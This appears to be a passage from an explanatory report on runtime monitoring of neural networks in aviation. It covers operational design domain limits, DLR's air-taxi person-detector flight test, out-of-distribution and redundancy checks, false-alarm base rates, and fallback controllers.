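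Critics consider parts of the framework hard to apply. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) notes that EASA requires evidence of complete ODD coverage. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on deriving a component's ODD from assumptions about the whole system. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

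### The air taxi's limits and sub-monitors

The German Aerospace Center (DLR), where Torens and colleagues work, tested a monitor of this kind in October 2022. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi approaching its landing site. An air taxi must not land if anyone is on the pad, so a neural network searched the images from the drone's downward-facing camera for people.

| Parameter | Limits for the aircraft (OD) | Limits for the person detector (ODD) |
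|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No direct limit, but checks on image properties |

The team chose the detector's limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes a person's shape in it.

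Each parameter has its own small monitor. The altitude monitor subtracts the mapped terrain height from the drone's satellite altitude. Other monitors compare speed and camera angle with their limits. The area monitor checks which zone the drone is in, whether it is inside a "tube" around its planned route, and whether it reaches each waypoint in time. During the test, the area monitor correctly detected that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to another.

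Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, automate the process of turning written limits into a working monitor. An engineer enters the limits in a modelling tool, which exports them as a text file, and a program turns each upper or lower bound into an alarm condition. This removes one source of copying errors, but it cannot make a condition measurable. An engineer can write "cobblestone" into an ODD even if no sensor on board can tell it from concrete. Some vague conditions can be defined through measurable ones. For example, rain can be defined as "light" when droplet size and rainfall rate are both below set values.

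A separate monitor examines the images. It computes four numbers for each one: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how widely the pixel values are spread, a stand-in for contrast) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. It then compares them with the same numbers for the training images. An image can have an ordinary value on every measure and still be unusual, for example if it is fairly dark but has very many edges. The monitor therefore also uses the Mahalanobis distance d, where x is the list of four numbers, μ their average in training and Σ a table of how they vary together:

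d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Images beyond a chosen distance count as out-of-distribution inputs. A safety switch accepts the detector's results only if neither the parameter monitors nor the image monitor has raised an alarm.

### What the flight test showed

The drone made twelve flights and took 6,993 images, with mannequins in place of people. In six flights, the team deliberately exceeded at least one of the detector's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The team then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand.

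| Images | Share of people found | Share of detections that were people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 74% |
| Within the limits on altitude, speed and angle | 87% | 96% |

The limits clearly separate conditions where the detector works well from those where it often fails. The test doesn't show that the limits are in the right place, because that would take flights just inside and just outside each one. Every flight within the limits was planned at 5 metres per second, so there is little evidence for speeds up to 10, and the declared ODD was wider than the validated envelope.

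The images cover combinations of measurements even more sparsely. Three flight parameters and four image properties make seven measurements, and dividing each into ten steps gives ten million combinations. The 6,993 images can cover at most 0.07 per cent of them. Many combinations never occur or make no difference, but an applicant would have to show which ones.

The detector is also not valid for the end of any landing, because its lower altitude limit is 20 metres. An air taxi descending at 2 metres per second spends its last ten seconds below that limit, and someone could walk onto the pad in that time. The designers would need training images from lower altitudes or another way to keep people off the pad.

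On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a damaged camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed. The edge measure was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so a threshold between those values would separate them. The monitor could detect this fault because one of its four measures happened to respond to it, but it would miss a fault that left all four unchanged.

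The team did not connect the monitor to the autopilot. A warning light comes on when the monitor filters out images, and a counter shows how many it filtered out in the past 30 seconds. The pilot can still see the picture and decides whether to continue.

### What each type of monitor misses

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors by what they examine.

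| Monitor | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Listed parameters, such as altitude | Unlisted conditions, and listed ones that no sensor measures |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | Whether the input resembles the training data | Errors on familiar-looking inputs |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor | The network's internal values or its output | Errors that look normal inside the network |

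ODD monitors are usually simple rules, so engineers can verify them like ordinary software. The other two typically learn what is normal from data, which makes them harder to certify.

Some output checks use redundancy instead of learned patterns. Satellite receivers have long done this through receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time. With six, it can check whether all the measurements agree, and a faulty satellite produces a mismatch.

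*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts the method to a network that marks points on a runway and estimates how uncertain each point is. Suppose that the network marks the four corners. This gives eight numbers, and the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so two numbers are left over for checking. The software finds the position and orientation that fit best and adds up the remaining misfits r, each divided by its expected error σ:

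Q = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + … + (r₈/σ₈)²

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate, the chance that Q exceeds x when nothing is wrong is exp(−x/2). An alarm threshold of 9.2 therefore gives false alarms on 1 per cent of images, and a threshold of 27.6 gives them on one in a million.

A higher threshold lets larger errors through. The best fit also shifts towards a wrong point, which hides part of that point's error. With eight coordinates and six unknowns, only a quarter of the squared error in one coordinate remains in Q on average. One coordinate typically has to be off by five or six times its expected error before Q reaches 9.2, and by about ten times before it reaches 27.6.

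*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) deals with undetected errors. A protection level bounds how far off the calculated position could be without the check detecting it. If that bound is above the alert limit, which is the largest safe error, the system should not be used for the landing, even if no alarm has sounded.

The redundancy check fails when the errors are consistent with one another. If the network marks all four corners of a neighbouring runway of the same size, the points fit a position perfectly and Q stays small. An ODD monitor that compares the computed position with satellite navigation could catch this, but not when the satellite signal is jammed, and jamming is one reason to land by camera.

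### Detection rates on runway images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested one simple monitor of each type on LARD, a set of runway images. LARD's 12,212 synthetic training images come from Google Earth Studio. Only 64 per cent of them fell within the team's specified operational design domain (ODD), although LARD was made for this kind of task. The team removed the rest, trained a small runway-detection network on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

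The ODD monitor checked only whether the aircraft's position and attitude fit a standard landing approach, because the images came with no weather data. The out-of-distribution monitor used the same four image properties as the DLR drone. The third monitor recorded the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and flagged values outside that range.

The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images, by a fairly strict accuracy standard. The table converts the published results into rates.

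| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The network is wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images, so if a monitor rejected images at random, about 20 per cent of those it rejected would be ones the network got wrong. The position and image monitors do little better. The three monitors together reject 41 per cent of the images, and the network is still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the rest.

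The DLR's parameter checks were far more useful, probably because its drone went well beyond the limits. An ODD monitor can exclude flights at 80 metres if the network was trained on images taken below 50, but it can do little about errors that occur throughout the permitted range.

The team then degraded the test images artificially. Four of the fifteen results show how differently the monitors respond.

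| Degradation | Network wrong | Wrong results caught by image properties | Correct results rejected by image properties | Wrong results caught by internal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% |
| Thick fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

In thick fog, the image monitor rejects nearly every image, although the network is still right on 71 per cent of them. This effectively rules out landing by camera in fog, which may be sensible. The frosted-glass blur is more worrying because it nearly doubles the network's errors and the image monitor misses most of them.

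The monitor of internal values fails under strong noise because the noise disrupts the network that supplies those values. Tesla's degradation detector similarly depends on the cameras it checks. The paper recommends running the ODD monitor first, then the image monitor, and then the internal-values monitor only on the inputs that remain. It concludes that the monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

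### Can software learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs?

The thick fog results illustrate an argument from Guérin and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023). According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, they showed that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. A network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. They proposed that a monitor should predict whether a given network will be wrong on a given input.

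The runway experiment, which involved three of the same researchers, partly tests that proposal. On ordinary images, the monitor of internal values caught as many errors as the image monitor and rejected fewer than half as many correct results. On heavily degraded images it was much worse. Predicting errors directly is therefore a better goal, but checks on the input are still necessary.

Fang and colleagues studied the problem more generally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They proved that, in several broad settings, no learning method can be guaranteed to find a near-optimal detector, however much training data it has.

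One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that the training images include some hazy days, and that the detector should reject fog. Some images could come from either. Let the overlap be the total probability that the two kinds of image have in common, from 0 if they never look alike to 1 if nobody can tell them apart. Then for any detector,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ overlap

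A detector can have 1 per cent false alarms and 1 per cent misses only if the distributions of images from inside and outside the envelope overlap by at most 2 per cent. More training images or a larger network cannot reduce this overlap, but a different sensor can, because fog and haze may produce similar camera images and different radar returns.

The other obstacle is that the training data contain no examples of what the detector should reject. Two detectors can give the same results on every training image but different results on images with snow, and nothing in the data shows which one is right.

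Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when the possible inputs are suitably restricted. Their theorems rule out a guarantee for every condition, but a detector may still be useful in a narrower setting. This is a good reason to check the listed parameters first, because once simple rules have excluded night, high altitude and unfamiliar airports, the learned detector has fewer kinds of unfamiliar image to recognise.

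### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor far better than those in the runway experiment would raise mostly false alarms if envelope exits are rare. Suppose that one moment in 10,000 is outside the envelope, and that the monitor detects 99 per cent of those moments and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In a million moments:

- 100 are outside the envelope, and the monitor raises an alarm in 99 of them
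- 999,900 are inside, and it raises an alarm in 9,999 of them

The chance that an alarm is right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98 per cent

or about one alarm in 102. Detecting every exit instead of 99 per cent would barely change this. Reducing false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make about half of the alarms right. To make nine alarms in ten right, the monitor could have only about one false alarm in 90,000 moments.

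The absence of an alarm is much more informative. Only one of the roughly 990,000 moments without an alarm is outside the envelope, so when there is no alarm, the probability of being outside falls from one in 10,000 to about one in a million.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where the aircraft flies. If fog is forecast and one moment in ten is outside the envelope, 92 per cent of the same monitor's alarms are correct. Pilots could reasonably respond differently to the same warning light on clear and foggy days, and so could software that received the weather report.

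### Averaging over time

Cameras supply many images a second, so a monitor can wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and 99 per cent of the triple alarms would be right. The DLR's detector processed up to 15 images a second, and at that rate the delay would be a fifth of a second.

However, consecutive images are nearly identical, so whatever causes a false alarm in one usually remains in the next. If each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of repeating, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 per cent, and only about 1.2 per cent of triple alarms are correct. Averaging removes flicker in the monitor's output but not persistent errors, such as repeated false alarms caused by an unusual runway surface.

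Averaging for longer helps more but delays the warning. A common method is the exponential moving average, which combines each new reading x with the previous average:

new average = α × x + (1 − α) × previous average

If α is 0.1 and the reading jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average takes 16 images to pass 0.8. At 15 images a second, that is just over a second, and an airliner landing at 70 metres per second travels 75 metres in that time. This delay adds to D, the time until detection in the warning-time condition.

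*Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios* (Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker, 2026) uses this kind of average to detect roadworks as an exit from a car's ODD. A neural network finds objects such as work vehicles in the camera image. The software then uses these to estimate the distance to the nearest object, the probability of roadworks ahead, and a risk score that also accounts for workers. The score is meant to help choose a fallback, such as stopping.

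Their monitor detected the exit in advance in both scenarios tested, one on a straight road and the other just after a turn, where averaging has the least time to work. Roadworks have no equivalent of an altimeter, so the monitor has to recognise them with a learned model. An unusual arrangement of cones or vehicles could therefore make both the monitor and the driving software fail, which is the problem Waymo's cars had on freeways. The test was qualitative and gave no false-alarm rate, so nobody can yet calculate what share of the monitor's alarms would be right.

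### When a needless go-around is worth it

The simplest response to a monitor's alarm during a landing is a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. At an airport with 500 landings a day, a monitor that makes one decision per landing, with the same rates as before, would trigger about five needless go-arounds a day and one justified go-around every 20 days.

A low share of correct alarms does not by itself make the monitor useless, since a smoke alarm is worth having even if most of its alarms come from burnt toast. If p is the chance that an alarm is right, a go-around reduces the expected harm when

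p × harm of landing outside the envelope > harm of a go-around

With p at about 1 per cent, going around is justified only if landing outside the envelope is roughly 100 times as harmful. That may well be true if the aircraft could miss the runway, but not if it would only land a few metres off the centreline.

A go-around uses fuel, takes up a landing slot and puts an aircraft back among others at low altitude. A crew would get a needless warning only about once in 100 landings, but there would be about 100 needless warnings for every justified one. Crews who know this may stop trusting the monitor, and its detection rate would then no longer measure how well the crew and monitor perform together. A designer can reduce this problem with two thresholds, so that mild doubt triggers only a caution and strong doubt triggers a go-around. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before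 the final limit, to give pilots time to understand the situation.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

For some functions, the system can hand control to something simpler and carry on. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft from the standards body ASTM International, describes such an arrangement, which researchers also know as the Simplex architecture. It has four parts:

1. A complex function, such as a neural network that steers the aircraft, does the work in normal conditions.
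2. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching an unsafe state.
3. A recovery function, simple enough for engineers to verify in full, can keep the aircraft safe but may perform less well.
4. A switch gives the recovery function control when the monitor detects a problem.

Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function work, not that the complex function is always right. The approach is most useful when nobody can verify the complex function in advance, as with a large neural network.

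The monitor has to switch while the recovery function can still succeed. Suppose that a drone flies at 15 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and that its recovery function brakes at 3 metres per second squared (both figures are for illustration). Braking takes

15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres

If detection and switching take half a second, the drone travels another 7.5 metres. To prevent a crossing, the monitor therefore has to act at least 45 metres before the boundary, and earlier in a tailwind.

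The standard leaves the thresholds to the designer. According to Torens and colleagues, it also does not explain how the arrangement fits the usual aircraft certification process, in which the required rigour depends on how serious a failure would be.

If the drone flies near the edge of the detector's altitude range, small errors in measured height could switch the detector off and on many times a minute. A designer can prevent this by leaving a gap between the two limits, such as switching the detector off above 50 metres and back on only below 45. Under EASA's guidance, the system should disable a learned component that leaves its limits. Torens and colleagues ask whether the component may be switched on again afterwards. If it may not, one brief exit would disable it for the rest of the flight, and if it may, the designer has to show that repeated switching is safe.

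### When no safe controller exists

Handover works well for steering because engineers know how to write a simple controller that holds a course or levels the wings. It works less well for perception because no simple, verified program can find a person in a camera image. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks for such tasks. If the monitor rejects the network's result, the aircraft has no other result to use.

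An air taxi that cannot tell whether its pad is clear has to do something other than land there straight away, such as hover and look again, fly to another pad or ask a person to check. Torens and colleagues note that mistakenly detecting a person is not immediately dangerous as long as such an alternative remains. It becomes dangerous when none remain, which an attacker could cause by triggering false detections at several landing sites at once.

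Suppose an air taxi has enough battery for three landing attempts at different pads, and its monitor wrongly rejects 1 per cent of attempts. If the rejections are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. But if fog covers the whole city, the monitor will reject all three attempts for the same reason, as will the monitors on every other air taxi in flight. As in the San Francisco blackout, a fallback that works for one vehicle can fail for a fleet. Unlike a robotaxi, an air taxi also cannot stop where it is, because hovering drains the battery quickly.

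In the DLR's design, the pilot is the last resort and can look at the same camera image. This is reasonable when the network fails on an image a person can easily read, but it doesn't help when the lens is covered or fog hides the pad. The Level 3 operations that EASA's proposed third issue covers may also have no pilot. An air taxi without a pilot would need its fallback arranged before take-off, such as enough reserve battery to reach a fenced or staffed pad where it can land without using its camera to check for people.
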